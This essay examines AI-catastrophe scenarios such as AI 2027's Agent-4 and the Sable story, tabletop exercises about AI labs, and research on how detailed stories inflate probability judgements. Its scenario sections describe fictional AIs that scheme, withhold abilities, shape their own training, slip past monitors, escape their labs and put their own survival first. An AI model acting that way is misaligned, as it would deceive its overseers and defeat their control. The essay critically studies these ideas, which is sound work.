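METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that the length of coding task AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months after that. To forecast AI's programming ability, Kokotajlo and colleagues extended this trend and added estimates of the gap between METR's tasks and real work. They warned that their forecast was much less grounded after 2026, and that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. When they published it, 2027 was their most likely year for AI that can do anything a human can, but their median estimates were later.

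If the scenario's dates are wrong, the memo, leak and vote could still happen a few years later, but a slower pace of progress would matter more. OpenBrain's leaders make their decision when a year's progress takes a week, so any delay for further tests seems enormous. At a fifth of that speed, the safety team would have more time to find more than circumstantial evidence, and the vote might never be necessary.

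A footnote to *AI 2027* casts doubt on one of the plot's most important events, the discovery of Agent-4. It says it is "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4, because Agent-4 is better than humans at the relevant work. *AI 2027* also expresses uncertainty about how much effort or expertise a leading company would devote to looking. Without the discovery, there would be no memo to leak and probably no committee, and Agent-4 could build its successor with little debate. A reader who came away expecting a public warning before a disaster would have learned nearly the opposite of the view in the footnote. A busy official could easily miss that footnote, and Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

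The leak in AI 2027 is harder to believe than it first seems. By October, OpenBrain has removed people it thought might become whistleblowers, and the government has wiretapped the staff. Only about ten alignment researchers, who try to make AI do what its makers intend, work inside the secret project, so if one of them leaked the memo, investigators would have a short list of suspects. Somebody might do it anyway, perhaps because of what happened to their colleagues, but AI 2027 gives the whistleblower one sentence and no motive. A workplace story would probably have been about this person. The scenario draws on Kokotajlo's experience working at OpenAI, so it is an informed guess, but outsiders can't easily check it.

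AI 2027 reaches its two endings through opposite 6–4 committee votes, but the identical margins don't mean the endings are equally likely. The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible to them. For the slowdown ending, they asked what would most likely leave humans in control. They were therefore writing toward a chosen outcome, which Kokotajlo had tried to avoid in 2021. Only two of the ten committee members need to vote differently, but they have the same memo and face the same public anger in both versions, so the scenario doesn't explain what changes their minds.

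The slowdown ending also works only if Agent-4 lets the committee lock its memory, even though Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and might notice the preparations. The race ending depends on Agent-4's successor being extremely good at politics within weeks, but a model could be brilliant at research and poor at company politics.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the group's earlier assumptions. It gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each a month behind, and revisits the assumption that OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. With rivals that close, the argument that a pause would give away the lead becomes harder to resist, and the OpenBrain committee would no longer speak for the whole American industry.

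### Sable and the dispute over parables

OpenBrain's staff argue about the danger, but no alarm ever goes off at Galvanic, an invented company in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. One of the three parts of this 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that superhuman AI would kill everyone, is a story about Galvanic's model, Sable. The video channel AI in Context adapted the story, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the original at length.

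Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours and gives it a large set of mathematical problems. Sable reasons mostly in lists of 16,384 numbers instead of words. If each list were worth one English word, a person would need about 14,000 years to think the same thoughts. Galvanic has half a dozen safeguards against escape, all of which worked on earlier models. But Sable's way of thinking changes so much during the run that the safeguard meant to raise an alarm fails to detect what is happening.

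Sable knows that the next day's training will strengthen whatever thoughts led to correct answers, so it builds the thoughts it wants to keep into its solutions. It solves a few of the problems but holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture still unproven when the book came out, because the proof would attract attention. Later, its copies break into Galvanic and substitute their own version for a smaller model the company is making. Sable also builds a specialist in biomedicine, and a pandemic follows.

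In the Galvanic scenario, only the AI, Sable, knows the secret, so the lab's staff have nothing to leak. Whistleblower protection, which would have helped at OpenBrain, can't help when no employee knows that anything is wrong. A lab that found the Sable scenario more believable than the Agent-4 one would fund better detection before turning to committees.

AI in Context made its version of Sable more like current models, so it reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. The channel explained that more capable versions of existing technology might be dangerous enough. In *AI 2027*, however, Agent-3 switches from text to a form of reasoning that people can't read. The scenario notes that if models still thought in mostly honest English, bad intentions would be much easier to notice and the whole story would be more optimistic. If Sable's thoughts are readable, anyone retelling the story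 has to explain why nobody at Galvanic reads them in time, or why the written reasoning is misleading.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the book uses stories in place of evidence. They founded Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that their critics say their work will destroy the world. Besides Sable, they criticize the chapter on why AI would develop the wrong goals, where they found about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about another invented model, and almost no empirical research. They ask for a theory that can be tested by its predictions about earlier systems, not for proof from a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet.

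In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the story shows how the abstract arguments in Part I of the book could fit together, and that their case rests on those arguments. They chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write, and they accept that any of its details could be wrong. They also think the real future will be too strange and messy to make a convincing story, so theirs is "more plausible, and thus less realistic." In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they made events especially slow and easy to follow, and that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible.

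This is a good defence of the Sable story, because an illustration doesn't need to be evidence if the argument is elsewhere. It is a weaker defence of the book, because the alien dialogue and the other invented model are in Part I, where the reader is supposed to find the argument.

The complaint about stories reflects a disagreement over whether training gives developers what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but also gave them other desires, such as a taste for ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly, so the results of training should be more predictable. They add that the misbehaviour listed in the book's online appendix, such as blackmail, cheating and flattery, looks no more alien than human behaviour.

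One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay answered that developers adjust all those connections using a simple scoring rule, without understanding what most of them do. This seems right, and it brings the dispute back to Cotra's question about what the scoring rewards. Another reader pointed out that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a human with unlimited power and selfish goals would be dangerous too. Barnett and colleagues can fairly reply that Yudkowsky and Soares did make the stronger claim. Neither the Sable story nor the list of misbehaviour settles the dispute, because a model could cheat with either alien or human motives.

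The Sable story has more to do with the book's claim that humanity gets only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods can be tested only on AI that is too weak to win, and must then work on AI that is strong enough to kill everyone. In the story, Galvanic's safeguards worked on every earlier model but fail on Sable. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division. They expect AI to spend time at a level of power similar to that of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they think people can find and fix problems during that time. They also note that OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 through ordinary testing and repair.

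That record is good evidence that repeated repair works on models that can't defeat their makers, but it doesn't show whether the repairs would hold on one that could. A better objection to Sable is that AI might pass through intermediate levels of power, whereas the story assumes a sudden jump. Yudkowsky and Soares outline a gradual version, but don't write it out, in which people keep patching their models until, one ordinary Tuesday, the models together become strong enough to win. That story would be more useful to a lab, because its author would have to explain what staff learned from years of smaller failures and why that wasn't enough.

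Barnett and colleagues hardly dispute that a hostile superintelligence would win, so readers can judge this point only by the book's arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that nearly all paths end in ruin. They admit that ten or a hundred stories would support this better than one, but say they had no room for them. Even a hundred stories would be weak evidence if all their writers already expected ruin.

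They encourage unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories, and say that the optimistic ones tend to rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, which is detailed and fairly hopeful, is open to both criticisms. Agent-4 fails to stop the committee from cutting its copies off from one another, and about three months later OpenBrain has a model that shares its makers' goals and is roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October. A defender of this ending could start by explaining how a lab would isolate the copies or build such a model.

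## What do tabletop exercises about AI labs reveal?

In *AI 2027*, the same small team wrote both 6–4 votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. A tabletop exercise could instead give ten people the memo and let them vote. The person playing the President might ask something the writers never thought of, and the person playing the chief executive might lose patience and resign. Exercises appeal to people who study how a lab could fail mainly because no single author controls what everyone does. But somebody still wrote the memo, chose the roles and set the time limit, so a reader can learn most from the choices the players were free to make.

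### How an exercise runs

In Intelligence Rising, the exercise about AI races, players form teams that each represent a country or a whole company. The briefing slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, list the options as the United States, China, the Chinese internet company Tencent, and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The organisers invite people with a background in developing or regulating AI and ask them to act as their country or company might.

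Next, the organisers describe a starting situation. In RAND's exercise about rogue AI agents, the players learned that a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had launched it. Smith and colleagues set the crisis only 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that politics and technology had otherwise hardly changed, so officials could rely on what they knew about their own agencies.

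Play then moves in rounds, each representing days, months or years. Within a round, teams choose their actions and bargain, sometimes in private. For example, a team playing a lab might quietly offer the US government early access to its next model if inspectors stay away, while the team playing China tries to steal the same model. Neither team knows what the other has done. Both tell the facilitator, who decides whether the theft works, whether the lab notices, and what the newspapers report at the start of the next round. Facilitators settle such questions with rules, dice, their own judgement or a mixture.

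After the exercise, the group discusses what happened. RAND's facilitator asked players to review the advice they had given in the first turn, now that they knew AI agents were responsible. In some of RAND's exercises, players also work backwards to find what could have prevented the crisis. A player who has just recommended confronting China over an attack it didn't launch has a specific reason to say what information was missing.

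### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities designed the game Intelligence Rising to let decision-makers test their assumptions about AI, according to the *Intelligence Rising* page by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The game has five versions, including an online game, a tabletop game and an educational board game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues used the experience of the three lead facilitators to draw lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

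Players often stole model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. A theft may therefore erase a lab's one-year lead within a day, much as OpenBrain lost its lead when Chinese spies took Agent-2. A lab that expects a theft might slow down to improve its security, or it might rush to use the model before a rival does.

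Players also made international agreements in many games, then found ways to strain them. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game.

It is easy to see why the firms in these exercises stress safety to governments but neglect it internally. A player can promise safety work during a negotiation without giving anything up, and only later has to choose between doing that work and keeping up with a rival. Because the same few people make the promise and break it, they look hypocritical. At a real lab, a policy team in Washington might make the promise, and a research manager in California might break it without having heard of it. That would still be a failure, but the lab could fix much of it by keeping a list of its promises and sending it to the people who plan the research.

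Because each team represents a whole company, the game has little room for characters like those in the workplace stories. Nobody plays a researcher who wants a promotion, or a tester who has to rely on what that researcher sends. Team members may argue about strategy, but they mostly know the same things, and a cover-up inside a company requires some people to know less than others. Organisers could make a cover-up possible by giving members of the same team separate private instructions. For example, only the head of research might learn that a model copied itself to another computer last night, and that a bonus depends on launching the model next month.

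Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss the limits of the game separately from the limits of their study, since even a realistic game is of little use if its observers remember it badly. Three facilitators were looking back over nearly four years, and they would probably remember a spectacular theft better than a quiet round in which good security deterred the thieves. They had also ruled on many of the events they later described. Avin helped create the game and co-wrote the paper, which brings deep knowledge of the game but also a reason to find it worthwhile.

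The team planned a separate study of the participants. Such a study could show whether playing changes what people believe about AI races, but only if the researchers ask them before and after the game. They would also need a comparison group that spent the same afternoon reading or listening to a talk. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether people had learned from the game or just from several hours of thinking about AI.

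### The players' choices and the designers' rules

Even across 43 games, an outcome can recur because of a rule of the game. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempted theft has a 30% chance of success and that players make five attempts per game. The chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so we would expect at least one theft to succeed in about 83% of games, or about 36 of the 43. If the designers had set the chance at 5%, we would expect a successful theft in only about 10 games.

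The players make the same five attempts to steal weights in both cases, and they would make fewer if they had more to lose from a failed theft. A careful reader would therefore want to know how often players tried to steal weights, what they thought they would lose if caught, and who set the odds of success. If security experts who know how labs protect their models set the odds, the thefts are more informative, though most of the information then comes from the experts.

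Designers can check how much a rule matters by changing it and leaving everything else alone. For example, they could run half the games with excellent security at the labs to see whether fear of theft makes players race. They could also ask several facilitators to rule independently on the same set of moves. If one lets a theft succeed and another has the thieves arrested, much of the variation between games comes from the facilitator. Comparing the five versions of Intelligence Rising might also help, because an outcome that appears under quite different rules is less likely to come from any one rule.

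Both the rules and the briefing influence how people play. The briefing slides present the game as a way to experience the dynamics of future AI development and get ahead of the problems. A player who reads this will expect a race and some problems, and may feel that a sensible, uneventful game would disappoint everyone. Organisers could describe the game more neutrally to some groups and see whether those groups race less.

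Language models can now play every role in an exercise, which makes hundreds of runs practical, but more runs will not correct the misleading results of a bad rule. Researchers have checked role-play against real conflicts whose outcomes they already knew. Nobody can yet do this for a race to build superhuman AI, so designers have to check smaller parts of the game, such as how well a player's choices match those of a real executive who faced a similar decision.

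### Playing the rogue AI

The AI Futures Project also runs an exercise set in the world of *AI 2027*. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, the AI researcher Steven Adler describes a session in which he played the AI. About a dozen people sat at a conference table, including one playing the US President, one playing the President's chief of staff, and one representing everybody working on AI safety. A facilitator from the project guided them. Each 30-minute round covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace of the scenario.

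Adler's first task was to roll dice to find out what the AI valued. Adler and the project's members believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as people want, so whether the first powerful ones share human values may depend on luck. The result was bad for humanity, though the AI wasn't evil. It was to save itself whenever its survival conflicted with what was right for humanity.

The AI's values depend on a dice roll, so players can see more easily than readers of a short story that its hostility is an assumption, not evidence that AI will turn against people. They can still learn what they would do about a dangerous AI, such as how much reassurance they would want before giving it more power, or whom they would believe if it disagreed with the safety researchers. They would learn more by playing again with a roll that makes the AI friendly. If they handle the friendly AI and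 the dangerous one in the same way, they probably have no good method for telling the two apart.

Adler pointed out that the plans of a human playing a superintelligence are probably all worse than a real one's would be, so beating the AI in such a game shouldn't reassure anyone very much. The game could also overestimate the AI, because the human player understands how presidents and executives think and has probably read stories about scheming machines. A real model might be brilliant at research but miss an opening that any experienced office politician would see.

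The exercise borrows from *AI 2027*, which drew on earlier tabletop exercises, so a game that ends in a crisis like OpenBrain's does not independently confirm the plot. The evidence would be stronger if players who had never read *AI 2027* started from someone else's slower forecast and made the same decisions for the same reasons.

In the comments on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, one player thought they had learned about as much from an hour and a half in one game as from more than six hours in an AI Futures exercise. In both, the player wished they could trust the game to respond accurately to creative strategies, but the facilitator had time only for quick decisions.

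Facilitators' quick rulings can decide whether a safeguard works, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn about safeguards from the exercise. Suppose a player in charge of OpenBrain proposes locking Agent-4's shared memory, as the committee does in the slowdown ending. The facilitator may have a minute to decide whether Agent-4 would notice the preparations, a question that computer security experts could argue about for weeks. The rest of the game depends on the answer. Facilitators could at least write down such rulings and ask experts about the most important ones afterwards. If the experts disagreed with a ruling, the organisers would know which later events to ignore.

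### A strike at an AI company

In September 2025, nineteen leaders of the animal movement played a version of this exercise in Warsaw. The organisers had first run the AI Futures Project's game unchanged, then written a new scenario about animal welfare and revised the game again. Over three hours and four rounds, players represented governments, AI labs, meat companies, alternative protein makers, animal advocates, funders and the media. The game began in January 2029, with China using AI to manage caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa.

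During the game, animal advocates organised a strike by vegan employees at a major AI company over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly. Then US labs developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, so the company no longer needed the strikers. The US government ordered the company to fire them.

The game produced a specific failure mode that others could investigate, though a game can't show that AGI will make staff replaceable so quickly. Some safety researchers may plan to stay at a lab quietly and threaten to resign at the critical moment. Their threat weakens as models take over more of their colleagues' work, and it may be weakest when the models are most dangerous. A lab's board could ask how many researchers the company could lose before a training run had to stop, and how that number had changed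 over the past year. If it had risen quickly, staff who wanted to use their influence would have good reason to do so early.

The animal movement also gained when sympathetic employees at the labs became extremely rich and gave it hundreds of millions of dollars, thanks to relationships its funders had built early on. This result is plausible and fairly easy to act on, since funders lose little by getting to know people who never become rich.

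Some lessons about campaigning are less well supported. One player concluded that normal campaigning had lost all its power and had no time to work. A campaign that needs years of work is at a disadvantage in a game with four rounds. The lesson could still be right if AI progress is that fast, but the players had to accept that speed as an assumption.

The Warsaw game ended with the United States and China moving towards war, as an earlier run had. Rivalry between great powers might really push animal welfare aside, but the organisers had adapted a game about an AI race and later wished they had made more of the players' moves concern animals. They offered the results as a starting point for thinking about strategy and warned against reading them as a prediction. That warning seems right, given that a donor in the game tried to assassinate the President.

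### Four committees without a lab

RAND's "day after" exercises are shorter and leave less to the facilitator. They last two hours, require no preparation, and take each group through a prewritten crisis in two turns. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and prompts discussion. Notetakers record it, and analysts compare the notes from several runs. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, but every group faced nearly the same facts, so differences between groups came mostly from the players.

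Fifty people took part in the four runs of the rogue-agent scenario, which began in spring 2025. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts, who may reason very well about China but have probably never advised a President during a deadly crisis.

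The findings that all four groups shared deserve the most weight, since both officials and analysts reached them. Every group tried to work out who had launched the attack and worried about what would come next. They all wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but doubted whether the government could do it on a large scale.

Players wanted to mobilise quickly to prevent a move against Taiwan if China was behind the attack, but they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread if a rogue AI was responsible. A government could hardly do both at once, so the players looked for steps that made sense in either case, such as strengthening defences for power and water systems and isolating data centres that attackers might control. Officials could start on some of these now, without agreeing on whether rogue AI is likely.

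The National Security Council has no seat for an AI lab, and these players missed having one. Many noted that most AI expertise is in private companies, so the government might need the labs' help to analyse the agents. Some wanted a way to find out who owned the agents and whether they had been released by accident. If the agents had escaped from an American lab, the officials would have been asking for help from the company with the strongest reason to keep quiet. RAND could test this by adding a lab's chief executive who knows that one of the company's models went missing a week earlier. The other players would have to find out what the company knew, and the organisers could see which questions, threats or offers of immunity persuaded the executive to talk.

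### Rehearsals at the companies

AI companies also rehearse with the government, as in a joint simulation in June 2024. According to Firstpost's *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia working with US federal agencies*, such practice was essential because an attack on an AI system requires a different response from an ordinary hack. For example, a bank can restore a damaged database from a backup, but if someone secretly alters a lab's model, the lab may not know which saved copies to trust.

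*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that the government keep inviting companies to exercises such as Cyber Storm, which the US cybersecurity agency holds every two years. Companies don't always welcome officials who offer to help, and working together beforehand might build some trust. A company that learns from an exercise whom to call and who may share which records will be better prepared for many kinds of attack, even if the exercise didn't predict the right one.

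The companies' own exercises are harder to judge. OpenAI told Curi that it runs "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through a range of scenarios. That description could apply to a serious test of the company's defences or to an informal discussion. Anthropic declined to comment.

Most of the planning Curi describes concerns politics. In October 2026, the industry's planners assumed that Democrats would do well in the midterm elections and would move quickly to shut down AI after a catastrophe. They also expected serious obstacles, including a Congress that understands little about AI, an economy that depends heavily on building data centres, and the many capable models that anyone can already download.

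Industry planners have an interest in believing that a shutdown would be impractical, but they make a good point about downloadable models. A law requiring the largest companies to switch off their models would not remove downloaded copies from other people's computers. It could still be useful if the companies' own models were much more dangerous than those copies. A fair exercise would include someone whose job was to make a shutdown work, as well as people explaining why it couldn't.

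A lab that rehearses a catastrophe also needs to practise the technical part, such as stopping a training run at night when the person with the authority to stop it is on a plane. Companies have good reasons not to publish the results, which might help an attacker find their weaknesses. They could still show an outside auditor what went wrong in each exercise and what they changed before the next one. An auditor who saw the same problem in three successive exercises would learn something important about the company, even if every scenario was unrealistic.

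### Who is the audience?

Lawson calls the companies' exercises a kind of "nonofficial fiction" because companies use them to influence policy from outside, whereas a government uses its own war games to guide its decisions. Companies already publish research on security threats that doubles as advertising. Lawson thinks a "day after" exercise can also serve as advertising, aimed at Congress.

Lawson recognises a script from thirty years of argument about cybersecurity, in which catastrophe is certain, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless stories frighten policymakers into acting first. Two of the four groups in RAND's exercise followed part of this script. They chose to discuss the public's reaction, and in the first turn they concentrated on preventing panic. An exercise made up of officials and analysts can't show whether the public would panic, so researchers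 would do better to study how people behaved during real blackouts and bank failures.

Lawson's examples include the exercises *Eligible Receiver* and *Cyber ShockWave* and the films *Cybergeddon* and *American Blackout*. He notes that some such productions took place in secret, some were televised, and some were little more than marketing for security companies. They differ a good deal in value. In *Eligible Receiver*, in 1997, government hackers broke into real Pentagon networks, so officials learned about actual weaknesses. In *Cyber ShockWave*, in 2010, former officials acted out a crisis meeting that CNN broadcast.

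An AI lab could learn from *Eligible Receiver* by asking a trusted team to try to take a harmless set of model weights out of the building, or to hide a fake incident from the auditors. If the team succeeded, the lab would have seen its own safeguards fail and wouldn't need to decide whether the story was plausible.

Lawson accepts the case for rehearsal. He agrees with President Eisenhower that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and he credits political scientists with making war games more systematic. He objects to what companies do with the stories. An exercise could both prepare a company and help it lobby.

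Evidence about what happened after the exercises would help show which purpose mattered more. If the exercises led to briefings and draft laws but few changes inside the companies, Lawson's suspicion would look justified. He could be right even though the companies kept their planning private. Advertisers usually want attention, but private briefings are enough if the audience is Congress.

Lawson also warns that frightening stories often backfire, and reporting later that month partly supported this. According to Kommersant's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of another report by the American outlet, members of Congress and White House officials had come to see the leaders of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic as an enormous political burden. They complained that the executives kept switching between promising prosperity and predicting doom, which made the public more afraid. This reporting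 is weaker evidence about exercises than about public warnings, and an irritated politician might still vote for the law a company wants.

The politicians also complained that Anthropic had withheld information about incidents in which AI models affected government websites. If they were right, the company needed practice in promptly reporting a small incident to an agency more than it needed to prepare for a public revolt after a large one. It could rehearse this with a past incident instead of an invented catastrophe, by giving staff the records and timing how long they took to inform the agency.

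## Does a detailed story make a failure seem likelier than it is?

Yudkowsky argued in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) that people shouldn't use stories as evidence about AI, eighteen years before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* told the story of Sable. He wrote that more than half the time, people responded to the subject of advanced AI by bringing up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. None of them claimed that these stories were true, but Yudkowsky thought the stories were distorting their judgement.

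### The case against fictional evidence

He begins by arguing that writers choose events that are entertaining, even when other events are more probable. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes defeat an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. A story in which Magma's lawyers reject the researcher's tool on the second day wouldn't be much fun either.

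Even a writer who cares only about accuracy has to pick one event at each point in the plot, including when they don't know what would happen. Yudkowsky shows this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45%. Real stories leave such numbers out, so readers can't see where the author was guessing. In AI 2027, for example, a forecast based on years of data and a guess about a whistleblower appear in the same confident prose.

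Readers then begin their thinking with the story, which Yudkowsky considers a mistake even if they go on to doubt it. He measures evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds that a claim is true. If a claim as specific as the plot of *The Matrix* starts with odds of 1 to 2¹⁰⁰, 98 bits of evidence raise the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and five more raise them to 8 to 1, or 89%. Nearly all the evidence is needed just to make the claim worth considering, and someone who opens the discussion by asking whether AI will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

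A critic could answer that people can ask about a claim without giving it a 20% chance. Asking does harm only if thinking about a story raises people's estimates or keeps them from thinking about anything else.

Yudkowsky believes a detailed story makes a failure seem likelier than it is, and that knowing the story is invented doesn't help much. Nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the Terminator films, but people cite the films as if the war had happened on some other planet. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. He once caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. When someone cited a character from a Vernor Vinge novel to show that connecting brains to computers wouldn't make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was defending the abilities of someone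 who had never existed.

This part of the argument depends on a claim about psychology. In support, he wrote that a glimpse of a single word can strongly influence people's probability estimates, but several famous experiments of that general kind later failed to replicate. Experiments on scenarios themselves are more relevant.

His objection doesn't rule out every use of fiction. He would let people say that Vinge chose to portray the character in a certain way, and give that choice as much weight as Vinge's opinion deserves. He could defend the Sable story similarly, since he and Soares say their case rests on separate arguments, but readers may not separate the story from the arguments.

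### Five steps and many paths

The probability that two events both happen can't exceed the probability of either one. For example, every case in which a model escapes from a lab and the lab hides it is also a case in which a model escapes. Someone who judges an escape and a cover-up together to be more likely than an escape, whether or not the lab hides it, has committed the conjunction fallacy.

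The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first step multiplied by the probability of each later step, given the ones before it. The following story about a lab uses invented numbers.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A new model learns to cheat on its safety tests | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| The testers miss the cheating | 0.7 | 0.49 |
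| The lab lets the model work on its own computers | 0.7 | 0.34 |
| The model copies itself to a server outside the lab | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| The lab hides the escape from the government | 0.7 | 0.17 |

A reader could find every step in a story more likely than not and still be wrong to expect the whole story to happen. If a story has five steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is about 17%.

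The result depends heavily on the probability given to each step. If each step had a probability of 0.9, the story's probability would be 0.59, and at 0.5 it would be 0.03. Steps in real organisations also tend to occur together. A lab that has missed the cheating may be careless in general, and so more likely to miss the copying too. A sceptic who ignores this can make almost any disaster look impossible by splitting the story into twenty steps and giving each a middling probability.

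The opposite error is to treat the 17% as the total chance that a lab hides an escape. A thief might also carry the model out, or the model might escape from a customer's computer after an honest release. Suppose there are ten independent paths to the same failure, each with a probability of 3%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. Showing that one of the ten is impossible lowers the total only to about 24%.

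Counting the possible outcomes isn't a reliable way to estimate a probability either. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander answered the economist Tyler Cowen, who had called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine. Alexander asked readers to picture an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium or convert us to their religion. If someone lists 99 such possibilities and adds killing everyone as the hundredth, the chance of being killed isn't therefore 1%. The items aren't equally likely or equally specific, and a clever person could keep adding more, just as a pessimist could list a hundred variations on one disaster.

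In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) noted that scenarios make it especially easy to underestimate the chance that a careful plan will fail. A plan succeeds through a series of likely steps, which are easy to tell as a story. A careful plan usually fails in one of many unlikely ways, and no single story covers them all. Suppose a launch is safe only if ten independent precautions all work, and each has a 97% chance of working. Everyone at the lab can picture the launch going well, and each possible failure looks remote, yet the chance that something fails is about 26%. Thinking in stories can therefore make a lab too confident about its own plans and make outsiders too sure of one particular disaster.

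### Forecasters and the invasion of Poland

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, using geometric means to limit the influence of a few high answers. The second estimate was more than three times the first, even though two events together cannot be more likely than either one alone.

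The effect was smaller in other problems. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in oil prices. Among 245 students in Canada, estimates were 2.2% for a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

The experiment shows that the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but not which group was further from the truth. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so none contradicted themselves. A forecaster who hadn't thought of Poland might reasonably raise their estimate when the longer version mentioned it, and then the group with the shorter question would be the one that was too low. Someone who worries more about labs after reading *You're Absolutely Right* could likewise have been misled by detail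 or have noticed a real danger.

Hints can't explain why people judge the more detailed option likelier even when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. When another group chose between $10 bets on the two options, 56% still picked the second, which could never be the better bet. Doctors made the same mistake with patients' symptoms. On average, 91% ranked a rare symptom combined with a typical one as more probable than the rare symptom alone.

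In the experiment closest to a cover-up story, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to rank what a police investigation might find about Mr P., a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and some students saw a version that added "to prevent him from talking to the police." The share who ranked the killing as likelier than Mr P. being a drug addict was 23% without the motive and 50% with it, even though he might have killed for other reasons. In problems of this type, a motive tended to raise the estimate if it was reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not the first thing that came to mind. Good novelists look for similar qualities in a motive. Readers may therefore find "an executive hid the accident because a big customer was about to sign" more likely than "an executive hid the accident."

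These experiments don't show how often people make the mistake, since Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce it. They also found ways to reduce it. When students estimated percentages of men, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When students instead estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, 25% made the mistake. That fell to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55.

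In *The illusion of replacement in research into the development of thinking biases*, Morsanyi, Chiesi and colleagues found that far fewer people made the error when both details in a pair fitted the description badly, though the rate stayed fairly high. In a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues found the effect for Linda but not for another character, James. The effect seems to be real but to depend on the story. Writers of stories about labs work hard to find details that fit, so their readers are probably still prone to the error.

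In his post *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky invites readers to ask how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Counting is a fair start, but some details lower a scenario's probability much more than others. Adding that a committee of ten votes 6–4 lowers it a lot, but adding that OpenBrain's researchers are tired hardly lowers it if they are already racing to finish before AI replaces them.

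### Elections, football and an invented disease

A story could also make an event seem likelier just by making it easier to picture. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 American presidential election. Some of his 97 students imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently been champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the exercise didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

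Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, but explaining it had no effect beyond that of imagining it. If the same is true of stories about AI labs, a reader who only pictures an escape could be affected as much as one who works out how it happened.

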